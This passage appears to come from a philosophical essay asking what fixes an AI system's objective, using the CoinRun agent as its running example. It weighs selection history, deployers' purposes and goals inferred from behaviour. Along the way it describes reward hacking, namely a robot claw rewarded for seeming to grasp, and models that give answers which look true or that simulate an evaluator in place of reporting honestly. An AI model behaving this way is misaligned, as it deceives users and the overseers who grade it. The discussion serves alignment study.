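In training, whatever took the agent to the coin also took it to the wall. The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" applies to such cases. He described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of increasingly fine sieves. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls are green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their small size, because their colour plays no part in getting them through.

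In CoinRun, only touching the coin earned points. Training therefore strengthened the habit of running right because it led to coins, and reaching the wall was a side effect, even though no training level separated the coin from the wall.

In CoinRun, anyone can find out what causes the reward by reading the program. Biologists rarely have such good evidence about what selection favoured. Shea's reply to Fodor about the frog, for example, relied on a causal story about nutrition that biologists have to reconstruct.

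The same reasoning counts against "a coin at the wall". The wall contributed nothing to the reward, so it is as irrelevant to the explanation as the exception in Millikan's quoverfly rule. The coin's location does matter, because running right would have earned nothing if the coins had been on the left. In Millikan's terms, a coin at the right-hand end is a Normal condition for running right to succeed. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent runs right without that condition and fails to do what running right is for. This would be true even if only one level in a thousand met the condition after release.

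Sober's distinction does not settle which of two successive causes a behaviour is for. Touching the coin caused the points, and the points caused a change in the weights, so the behaviour could be for either the coin or the points. Butlin's own explanation of such behaviour refers to "greater reward". Papineau faced the same choice between drinking and its later benefits, and his preference for the most immediate effect would favour the coin. Another reason to favour the coin applies to an agent whose inputs never include its score. Such an agent cannot respond to points and may receive none after training. If it received none and points were its objective, every run after release would be a failure, even one in which it took the coin. This reason would be weaker for a language model that reasons about how a grader will mark its answer.

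### True answers and approved answers

Language models raise a harder version of the question, because the people who train them often reward a sign of what they want rather than the thing itself. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the inner states of a model trained on text can be about anything beyond text. In the final version (2026), they say this requires suitable causal and informational links between the states and the world, and a history of selection that gave the states the function of carrying that information. They think human writing provides the links, since people write about the world they live in. They compare this with how most of us can think about enriched uranium without having been near any.

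Their main example of the second condition is fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model has the function of producing true statements, so it fails when it produces a false one. They add that the system's accuracy does not affect whether it has this function, citing, much as Papineau does, the frequent false alarms of prey animals.

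Sober's distinction weakens the step from feedback to truth. Touching the coin earns points directly, but an answer earns a high score only if it resembles answers that people have preferred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 850 of 1,000 answers are true and look true to the people ranking them, 50 are true but look false, and 100 are false but look true. If people always prefer what looks true, training favours 950 answers, including the 100 false ones. One could conclude that training selected the model for giving answers that look true, and that most of those answers were also true.

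A defender can reply that truth often helps to earn the reward, whereas the wall never did in CoinRun. People check some facts, and an answer may look true to them because it is true. This is a good reply for questions that people can check, but it doesn't help with the robot claw that supervisors rewarded for seeming to grasp a ball. If holding the claw in front of the camera earned every reward for that behaviour, the behaviour's function is to look like grasping, whatever the supervisors wanted.

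Another objection concerns the role of people in fine-tuning. In response to a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière summarising their argument, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work well, and that a human judges success in both cases. Cojocariu also maintains, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, that the grounding problem remains unsolved. The comparison with a controller shows that human tuning is not enough to make a system's states meaningful, but not that a human judge prevents functions from arising. Sheepdogs herd sheep because breeders judged their ancestors by how well they herded, and the function of the dogs' behaviour is still to herd sheep. Human judges are a greater problem for anyone who wants to explain where meaning comes from in the first place.

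Training a model only to make predictions can also produce states that track something specific. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, without a description of the rules or the board. Researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity that stood for a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat models of this kind as plausible cases in which training to predict moves selects for states that track the board. By Butlin's standard, such states could have functions without giving the model any goals.

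Several stages of training can leave a state with more than one function. An inner state may become established because it helps the model predict text, then persist through fine-tuning because it helps produce answers people like. Its function could then depend on how far back we look, as it did for the fish's stripe. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that the contents of a network's states may not match any human concept, and that the best theory of content for networks may differ from the theories philosophers developed for animals.

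### A network that does not respond to coins

The argument from reward identifies the outcome that training favoured, but the network may not have learned to detect that outcome. An inner state might, for example, become active when the end wall comes into view and never respond to coins. The agent runs right until the state is active, then makes a final jump, which in training always landed on the coin. Theories can differ about what this state represents even if they accept the same training history.

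On Millikan's theory, the state means there is a coin ahead, because the final jump earned points only when a coin was there. On Neander's theory, it means there is a wall ahead, because the state has never responded to coins, so training cannot have favoured it for doing so. The table compares this network with two others that might have done equally well in training.

| The state responds to | In a level with a displaced coin, the agent | Content based on past use | Content based on response |
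|---|---|---|---|
| Coins only | Goes to the coin | Coin | Coin |
| End walls only | Runs past the coin to the wall | Coin | Wall |
| Either | Goes to whichever it meets first | Coin | Coin or wall |

Theories based on use imply that the wall-detecting state represents the coin only if the relevant use is in the past. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a use principle on which a state represents something, roughly, when it drives behaviour directed at that thing. Applied to the agent's current behaviour, this principle makes the wall a natural candidate again, because the state now drives the agent towards walls. The same paper notes that researchers often interpret part of a network by altering its activity and observing how the output changes. Such an experiment could show that the state controls the final jump, but not why training kept that arrangement.

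The two verdicts on the wall-detecting network may be compatible, because Neander's theory concerns perception. A state that detects walls can guide behaviour whose function is to get coins, much as the rainforest frog uses pitcher plants to find water. On this view, the agent's objective is the coin, and the wall is only the cue it uses to find one.

This has an awkward consequence for goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent as competently pursuing the wrong objective. But if the function of its behaviour is to get coins, it is pursuing the right objective and failing. The same would be true of any agent whose training rewarded exactly the intended outcome, since training would have favoured its behaviour for producing that outcome. Goal misgeneralisation would then be impossible whenever the reward was correct, but those are the cases in which researchers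 say it occurs.

Someone who accepts this consequence can point out that a function sets a standard of success and does not predict behaviour. In a Q-learning version of the agent, suppose that the estimate for the final jump has reached 9. The agent jumps at a bare wall, receives nothing, and the run ends. The formula gives

$$0+0-9=-9,$$

so if training were still going on, it would lower the estimate sharply. By the standard that shaped the agent, the jump was a mistake.

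This is a good reason to call the run a failure in one sense. But training has ended, and the agent will keep running to bare walls. Its sensitivity to walls is a better guide to what it will do next than the reason training kept that sensitivity. An account based on functions can define what would count as success for the agent, but explaining the behaviour that led researchers to speak of a misgeneralised goal also requires facts about the agent's present mechanism.

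### Where averages return

Averages do enter the training process, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) observes that training tends to find solutions that fit the majority of the data. In CoinRun, let $w$ again be the share of levels with displaced coins. If $V_{\text{wall}}$ and $V_{\text{displaced}}$ are the agent's average returns in the two kinds of level, the gradient of its overall expected return is

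$$\nabla J=(1-w)\nabla V_{\text{wall}}+w\nabla V_{\text{displaced}}.$$

Each kind of level therefore influences the weights in proportion to how often it occurs. (Some training methods, such as minimax regret, deliberately change these proportions.)

In the example of the thousand levels, 30 have displaced coins, and the agent that runs to the wall gets the coin about 96.6% of the time. An agent that seeks coins and succeeds in 99% of all levels does better by

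$$0.03\times(0.99-0.20)=0.0237,$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. At 10 points a coin, this is an advantage of about 0.24 points per level. If no coins are displaced, the advantage is zero, and training has no reason based on reward to prefer the agent that seeks coins.

Even a real advantage may not determine which behaviour training produces. Suppose coins are hard to recognise, so the coin-seeking agent succeeds in only 96% of levels. Running to the wall then earns more on average, although it fails in most levels with displaced coins. Rare levels may also be missing from many updates. If each update uses 64 levels drawn at random and 3% of coins are displaced, about one update in seven will include no displaced coin. If one coin in 1,000 is displaced, about 94% of updates will include none.

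Frequencies can thus determine whether an agent seeks coins or runs to the wall, but they do not settle what the resulting behaviour is for. Two training runs, one with 30 displaced coins and one with 3, could happen to produce identical agents that run to the wall. Although the first run put more pressure on its agent to look for coins, running right persisted in both runs because it led to coins, so it has the same function in both agents. On the threshold version of the statistical view, by contrast, the two agents could have different objectives.

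The same is true of eagles and the habit of looking up in Papineau's monkeys, and the point also holds for Neander's theory. The share of displaced coins may affect whether a network becomes sensitive to coins, but once training is over, that sensitivity depends on the network's weights and not on the share of displaced coins.

An average could still enter the objective itself if the agent's goal were to maximise expected reward. Butlin defines the best policy this way, but the standard applies to policies rather than individual runs. If the objective is to get the coin, an agent with an excellent policy fails when it slips and misses, and one with a poor policy succeeds when it lands on the coin by accident, whatever reward either policy gets on average.

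This conclusion is most secure when only one outcome earns reward. Suppose a bug makes the program also award 10 points for touching the wall in 50 of the 1,000 levels. Running right would then have persisted partly because it led to walls. If we say it is still for getting coins because coins earned most of the points, we rely on a proportion of past rewards, much as Millikan appeals to the bulk of past successes. If we say instead that running right has two functions, we avoid counting, but the agent performs one function and fails at the other when it passes a displaced coin and reaches the wall.

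A more detailed history sometimes removes the need to decide which effect was more common. One part of a language model might make its answers sound confident while another part retrieves facts. Even if the people ranking the answers favored confidence in only 100 of 1,000 cases, that could explain why the first part persisted, and accuracy could explain why the second did. The two parts would then have different functions. Running right in the faulty version of CoinRun is harder to divide, because the same habit earned both rewards. Its history contains two causes, and we would have to count cases to rank them by how much each contributed.

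## Satisfaction conditions set by designers, deployers and users

The engineers who built the faulty version of CoinRun wanted the agent to get coins, and the points for touching the wall were a mistake, so they would not need to count past rewards to decide what running right is for. Most people would accept an explanation of a corkscrew's purpose in the same way: it is for opening bottles because people make and use it to do that. A corkscrew that snaps in its first cork has failed to do what it is for, even though it has no record of success.

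Trained networks are artefacts, so perhaps human purposes also settle what they are for. Philosophers disagree about how an artefact gets its function. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), some appeal to designers' intentions and others to users' practices and goals. Still others look at the artefact's role in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in managing email, or at its history of selection and use.

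### Deployment functions

The philosopher Iwan Williams defends a version of this view based on intentions in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper given in July 2026 at ESPP, a European conference on philosophy and psychology. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its content, and an etiological function is one that comes from a thing's causal history. Williams objects that philosophers have carried etiological functions over from biology to AI without enough argument, even though AI systems, unlike organisms, have makers.

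By the central definition, a system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the deployment function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

Suppose a delivery company downloads a network that its makers trained to sort holiday photographs, and uses it to spot damaged parcels. The network has a new function from the first day, and the company can identify that function without training records. If the network misses 700 of the first 1,000 damaged parcels, its function is still to find them, and each miss is a failure. This doesn't depend on whether a 30% success rate is high enough, or on whether parcels sent at Christmas are counted. Similarly, the CoinRun agent fails to do what its designers want when it runs past a displaced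 coin, even if it does so every time.

The word "normal" need not refer to frequencies either. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) draws on an account by Carrara and Vermaas that links an artefact's function to an operational principle (the rules by which its parts work together) and a "normal configuration" (the arrangement that people judge to embody the principle). Design practice and standards usually shape that judgement. If most owners of a car model disconnected its airbags, the normal configuration would still include working airbags. Common design practice may influence a standard, but once the standard exists, an engineer can look it up without doing a survey.

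### Parts that nobody designed

Intentions can give the whole system a function, but a theory of content also needs functions for the system's inner states. A watchmaker can intend a spring to drive the hands because she knows that the spring is there and what it will do. The people who trained the CoinRun agent had no such knowledge of a state that becomes active near the end wall. Hurshman concludes in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work.

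Williams replies that an intention can give a system's parts functions indirectly. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, whether or not anyone knows about F. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater partly because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans had no concept of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so Williams holds that forming the plates was the minerals' function.

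The comparison with a network is closer than it may look, because the builders did not put the minerals there, just as engineers do not put a wall detector into an agent. The geologists whose work Williams cites traced the minerals to reactions between water and rock.

Hurshman could still say that the plates are merely useful. Williams's definition is broad. If a car's engine sits over the driven wheels, its weight improves the grip on snow. If people use the car on snow, the definition makes pressing down on the wheels one of the engine's functions, and an unusually light engine fails at it, though few mechanics would call that engine defective. Williams could accept this result, since it does little harm, but it suggests that helping with a purpose is not quite the same as being for that purpose.

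The paper sets three requirements for functions that give AI states their content. One is that the functions be normative, so that a part can malfunction and not merely behave differently. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a weaker notion in 1975, in which a part's function is the role it plays in some capacity of the whole. Under that definition, a part that stops playing its role just has a different function. Deployment functions are normative because the system is supposed to do something, so a part that stops contributing to it has malfunctioned.

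Satisfaction conditions also have to allow for misrepresentation. Suppose a state in the parcel network contributes by carrying information about torn cardboard. If a shadow activates it, the state fails to perform this function and so misrepresents the parcel.

Historical functions also meet both requirements. Williams claims an advantage only on the remaining one, explanatory relevance. Researchers who study the insides of networks want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. They mostly ask how a component helps with the task people now use the model for, which may differ from what the component did in training.

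That fairly describes what the delivery company wants to know. Training history helps predict failures, since an engineer who learns that every training coin was beside a wall will know to test the agent with coins elsewhere. But Williams can treat that history as evidence about where the agent will fail without making it the source of the agent's function.

### Purposes in writing

A developer can also write down its intentions and rank them. For example, a company might write a code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above finishing a task. Under this code, a model must accept being shut down and must leave a task undone if it could finish it only by getting around the rules.

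Suppose a user asks a model under this code for a sales report, and the figures are behind an access restriction. The best outcome is a finished report with the restriction respected. An unfinished report with the restriction respected is second, and a report finished by evading the restriction ranks below both. This order is the same whether restrictions block one task in ten or one in a million. "Success" can mean either following the code or giving the user a report, and the order separates the two, since a model that stops at the restriction does only the first.

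Probabilities matter when the model has to act before the outcome is known. If a step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of interfering with a shutdown, the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the model may take it. A rule for such cases needs an estimate of the risk, and probably a reference class to base it on. But people don't need an estimate to establish afterwards whether they kept control of the model.

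If the company deployed an existing model to behave as the code requires, the model would immediately have that function on Williams's definition. On an account based on training, it would not have that function until the code had affected what training rewarded. Writing the code may not be enough, because a document may record what a company hopes to require later, or what its managers want and its engineers ignore. The document is therefore only evidence of a purpose.

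### When designers, deployers and users disagree

Williams's definition mentions people who design, deploy or use a system, and they may want different things. Suppose a games company uses the CoinRun agent to check that new levels can be completed. An agent that runs past a displaced coin and reaches the end has succeeded for the company but failed for the designers. The agent has both functions under the definition, which is consistent as long as we say whose purpose we mean. But the definition doesn't determine whether the run satisfied *the* objective.

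Legal philosophers face the same problem, since a law has many authors and even more users. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) cites Ehrenberg's view that a law's functions may change over time, so its current use should count for more than its original use. This view would suit the delivery company, but it would also mean that a chatbot malfunctions when it refuses to write a fraudster's scam letters. Giving priority to designers avoids that result, but then a company could never give a downloaded network a purpose its makers opposed.

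Counting users instead brings back the reference class problem. If 900 of 1,000 people use a chatbot for homework and 100 use it for legal advice, helping with homework would be its function. But we would still have to decide whether to count people or conversations, and over what period.

Ranking designers, deployers and users by authority avoids the counting. Deployers might be free to choose a purpose within limits that the designers set, and users within limits that the deployers set. This arrangement is sensible for a commercial product, but it comes from a view about who ought to be in charge, which isn't part of the parties' intentions unless they have all agreed to it. The view therefore has its own parameter sensitivity, since the result can depend on whose purposes come first, even though choosing that order doesn't involve choosing a population.

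### Cases that nobody thought of

The CoinRun designers may never have imagined a coin on a ledge halfway through a level, but their intention that the agent get the coin still covers that case. General concepts like "coin" apply to cases nobody has considered, which gives the designers' intention a large advantage over a list of past successes.

A harder case is one in which a bug lets the agent pass through solid walls, and it collects a coin that way. This seems to satisfy "get the coin", but some of the designers might say that it isn't what they meant. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) describes the mathematical objective used in training as a proxy for what people want. LaCroix holds that any such objective captures only some of the things people value, and argues that robust alignment requires linguistic communication, partly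 because people can combine words to state their goals as precisely as they like. The designers could have written "get the coin without passing through walls", but only if they had thought of that possibility beforehand.

The designers could also answer the question when it comes up, but their answer may be a new decision rather than a report of their old intention. We might therefore ask what they would have said beforehand. Suppose seven of the twelve designers would have accepted the coin and five would not. If the majority decides, the verdict depends on a population of designers, and adding the three artists who drew the levels could reverse it. If all twelve must agree, their intention doesn't settle this run either way. The second description seems more accurate, since a group that never considered a question often has no shared view on it.

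Even where the designers' intention is clear, something has to determine that their thoughts are about coins rather than round yellow things. Williams's account takes the content of human intentions for granted. That is reasonable in a theory of artefacts, since we can know what a corkscrew is for without a theory of mind's content. But if a statistical theory of human thought were correct, a reference class would help to fix what the designers want and therefore what the agent is for, so the account would not avoid frequencies.

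### What it takes to contribute

A clear intention can set a standard for the whole system without counting cases. Setting standards for the components is harder, because their functions depend on what they contribute, and a component may help in some situations and do harm in others.

Take the wall-detecting state again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the coin is at the wall, the agent gets it in 98% of levels with the state working and in 40% with the state disabled. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent gets it in 20% of levels with the state working and 30% without it, because without the state it sometimes wanders back and finds the coin. If $w$ is the share of levels with displaced coins, the state changes the agent's overall rate of getting coins by

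$$(1-w)(0.98-0.40)+w(0.20-0.30)=0.58-0.68w.$$

The state adds about 56 percentage points when 3% of coins are displaced and subtracts about 3 when 90% are. If "contributes" means "helps on average", the state has a function in the first setting and none in the second, so we again have to choose which levels to count.

Williams could reject the average because the purpose of the Roman harbour builders specifies the relevant circumstances. They wanted concrete that would last in seawater, so it doesn't matter that much Roman concrete was never near the sea. A deployer's purpose can be equally specific. If a company wants an agent only for levels with the coin at the end, those are the situations in which a component has to help, but a less specific purpose such as "get the coin" doesn't determine which levels are relevant.

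We could also look only at the runs in which the system does what it is for, and ask what explains its success. When the coin is at the wall, the wall detector helps explain why the agent reached it, however rare such levels are. This is close to Millikan's treatment of the hoverfly, except that the successes can be recent, or can be ones that would occur if people used the system as they intend. It doesn't use averages, and I think it is the best reading of the definition that the Roman example supports.

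It still needs more than one run. The paper describes a malfunctioning component as one that fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, so a component that fails today must owe its function to what it does, or would do, on other occasions. Some of those occasions will be flukes. A fault in the wall detector might once make the agent stumble backwards onto a coin, but nobody would say the detector is for causing stumbles. Millikan excludes flukes by appealing to the bulk of past successes. Williams, who wants component functions to be independent of training history, would need to appeal to something similar for present uses, or to explain why the stumble was an accident without mentioning how rarely it happens. An engineer who understood the mechanism could probably give that explanation.

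A system can also have a deployment function that it never fulfils. If someone deploys a network to predict lottery numbers, that is its deployment function, even though it fails every week. But no part of the network contributes to predicting the numbers, so on this definition no part has a function in that task, and none counts as misrepresenting next week's draw.

### What a system is for and what it pursues

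In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll argues that people can always understand opaque software at a higher level, through its design and its operational goals. This is enough for many purposes. For example, a regulator checking whether a lending program does its job can start from what the bank uses it for.

For the CoinRun agent, though, the designers' goal is a poor guide to behaviour, because anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the agent to turn back for a displaced coin. LaCroix writes that from a model's "perspective" the objective function simply is the objective, but here the function rewarded coins and the agent ran past them. We can use the designers' goal to judge that the agent failed, but not to determine which of the candidate objectives it was pursuing.

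The designers run one copy of the agent to collect coins, and the games company runs another to test levels. Both copies press the same buttons in every level, for the same internal reasons. But because their deployment functions differ, the same inner state might count as a sign of the coin in one copy and of the wall in the other. If the games company changed what it used its copy for, the content of that copy's state could change too, without affecting anything the agent did.

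This weakens the claim to explanatory relevance in the cases that worry safety researchers most. Suppose a chatbot deployed to answer questions truthfully contains a state that tracks what a grader will approve of, and that this state only ever makes its answers worse. The state contributes nothing to the chatbot's deployment function, so it has no deployment function of its own, and Williams's account gives it no content. But a researcher trying to explain why the chatbot misleads people would want to say that the state is about the grader. Williams could reasonably answer that such a state gets its content in some other way, perhaps from its training, but then deployment functions would not completely replace historical ones.

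A system's own workings may supply a standard that its makers never chose. The LessWrong essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* points out that an artefact's compensating mechanisms can work together to keep it directed at the same thing, and that this thing then defines what would count as the artefact being broken or fooled. Suppose an operator tells a camera to follow a red car, but it locks on to a red van. If the camera turns whenever the van turns, and finds the van again after a bus blocks the view, there is good reason to say it is following the van, whatever the operator wanted.

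## Goals inferred from behaviour and internal mechanism

The camera seems to be following the van because it keeps turning back to it when something gets in the way. We can judge this without knowing who built the camera or how often it works. Several views generalise this reasoning and hold that a system's objective is whichever one best explains what the system does, including what it would do if someone changed its circumstances.

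The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of inferring goals from behaviour. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace its circuits, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that a system has a desire if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and that no further fact about its internal mechanism is needed.

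When we take the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires together. We can predict that the CoinRun agent will run past a displaced coin by saying that it wants the wall, or by saying that it wants the coin and relies on walls to find coins. Both explanations also predict every move in the training levels. Any reason to favour one must come from cases outside the training record, or from a preference for one kind of explanation over another.

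### Rewards that fit the behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, instead looks for a reward function that observed behaviour would maximise. More than one reward function always fits the behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good.

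Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose we added a small reward for each step the CoinRun agent took towards the coin, subtracted some for each step away, and removed the net amount when the run ended. This would change the reward at almost every step, but it would rank whole runs in the same order, so the same runs would count as successes. The ambiguity between the coin and the wall is harmful because it changes which runs succeed.

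Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 how much depends on this assumption. They divided an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule for turning rewards into behaviour, so that the observed policy is $\pi=p(R)$. Two such pairs fit an agent that always runs to the wall:

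- The wall is worth +1, and the planner picks the action with the highest expected reward.
- The wall is worth −1, and the planner picks the action with the lowest expected reward.

The second pair describes an agent that hates walls and gets everything wrong. Both pairs produce the same behaviour in every possible level, so moving the coins and walls around cannot distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simpler explanation is not enough to choose between pairs of planner and reward function that fit the same behaviour. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes the program only slightly longer, however complicated the agent is. A pair whose planner ignores rewards and just outputs the observed behaviour is also about as simple as the simplest pair that fits, as is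 one whose reward function rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about the agent's preferences or its mistakes that observation cannot supply.

Dennett's stance already includes such an assumption, that the system is rational. This assumption rules out the agent that hates walls, and does so without counting cases. But it doesn't settle whether the goal is the coin or the wall, because an agent could rationally want coins and use walls to find them.

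### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but nobody thinks that this is its goal. The definition excludes the rock because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

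In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three and can go left or right. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. The mouse does better to go left. It also does better to set off to the left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that changes direction in both cases is choosing its direction for the sake of the cheese. A mouse that simply likes going right would not change.

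This approach replaces the reference class with a set of interventions. A researcher might have to watch many trials to find out what the mouse tends to do after an intervention, but it doesn't matter how often cheese moves outside the experiment. One suitable intervention can distinguish a goal of reaching the cheese from a preference for going right.

Someone still has to choose the interventions. Kenton and colleagues also require that the mouse be aware of the change, for example because it has learned from repeated trials. A mouse that keeps going right may not have noticed that the cheese has moved, so the test relies on knowing what the mouse's inner states register, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

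Kenton and colleagues' definition also implies that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents only when considered together with the process that created them, because their policies are fixed once training ends. Suppose a thermostat is connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

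The CoinRun agent does not change its policy when the coins move, but retraining it on the new levels probably would change it. By this test, the training process is the system that pursues coins. Theories based on functions give a similar result, since they also rely on what training rewarded, and neither approach predicts what the finished agent will do. The test is more informative about a language model that can read about a change and revise its plan during a single run.

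### Scoring a candidate goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score for how strongly a system's behaviour supports attributing a particular goal to it. The score measures how much better we can predict the system's choices by supposing that it pursues a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome, than by guessing at random.

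A system may pursue a goal badly, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the policy that achieves exactly that much utility on average and is otherwise as random as possible. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of all these policies, the score for an observed policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid\mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

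MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Suppose that a mouse can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model in the set also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is

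$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50,$$

compared with $\ln0.5\approx-0.69$ for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. The score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect, such as the advance of the CoinRun clock.

We can apply the measure to a simplified version of CoinRun in which each level is a corridor that forks. One branch ends at a wall, and the agent always takes that branch. In some levels the coin is beside the wall, and in the rest it is at the end of the other branch.

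| Share of levels with the coin on the other branch | Score for "reach the wall" | Score for "reach the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The coin's score rises again in the last two rows because a system that reliably avoids a goal is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a negative score to a system that does worse than chance. That would remove "reach the coin" from the last row, but "avoid the coin" would then fit exactly as well as "reach the wall".

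The wall scores higher than the coin whenever both kinds of level occur, even if only one level in a million has the coin on the other branch. How often each kind occurs affects only how much higher the wall scores. This is an advantage over a theory that relies on a threshold.

The ranking is less stable for an agent with mixed behaviour. Suppose that when the coin is away from the wall, the agent goes to the coin in bright levels and to the wall in dark ones. The wall then scores higher if most of these levels are dark, and the coin scores higher if most are bright. The formula averages over levels, so the ranking again depends on the reference class.

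A third candidate, "the coin in bright levels and the wall in dark ones", would fit this agent perfectly. A more detailed goal can always be made to fit at least as well as a simpler one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that scores for it only show how well a chosen model fits a system.

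One way to control the number of candidates is to decide in advance how plausible each is. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare drawing a policy at random with drawing a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. On their account, a policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. If the first method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the policy and the second has a 20 in 1,000 chance, the policy's score is the ratio, 20.

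This measure assesses whether a system pursues goals at all, not which goal it pursues. But it shows how a result can depend on a prior, a weighting of the candidate goals chosen before seeing the evidence. Xu and Rivera also consider a version that gives more weight to reward functions under which only a few states matter, and the same policy can score differently under it. The prior is a distribution over possible goals, not over situations, so it isn't a reference class in the usual sense, though it still has to come from something other than the agent's behaviour.

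### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Some pairs of goals agree in every case that training can include. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study an important example, the problem of training a system to report its beliefs honestly when people can't check its answers. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A system trained on these labels might learn to predict whether code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals call for different answers when the code has a flaw the engineer would miss.

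Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions that training can use, each of which is one way of setting up the environment. The training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions $U$ and $\tilde U$ if they have the same optimal policies in every one of these settings:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal{S}.$$

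Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. An objective $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from the training objective $U$ if, in some setting, every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. An agent's goal misgeneralises if its policies are optimal for $U$ throughout training, but in new settings are optimal for some other objective $\tilde U$ and very poor for $U$.

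The main proof starts with an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ in every setting. This agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, because training is ambiguous. But it does very badly by $U$ in some setting outside training, because the two functions diverge. A training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training could therefore produce this one.

The result implies that perfect feedback during training does not guarantee honesty. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some setting outside training, a method of this kind may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then on the paper's assumptions every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator, because doing so receives more reward than telling the truth.

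The first result shows only what may happen. It assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well in training, but real methods have biases that may favour one goal over another. It also concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it does not rule out using what goes on inside the system.

The definition of ambiguity does not depend on how common each setting is. A single training setting with a displaced coin would end the ambiguity between the coin and the wall, at least for an exactly optimal agent. But if such settings were rare, a real agent could ignore the coin in them and still score very close to the maximum.

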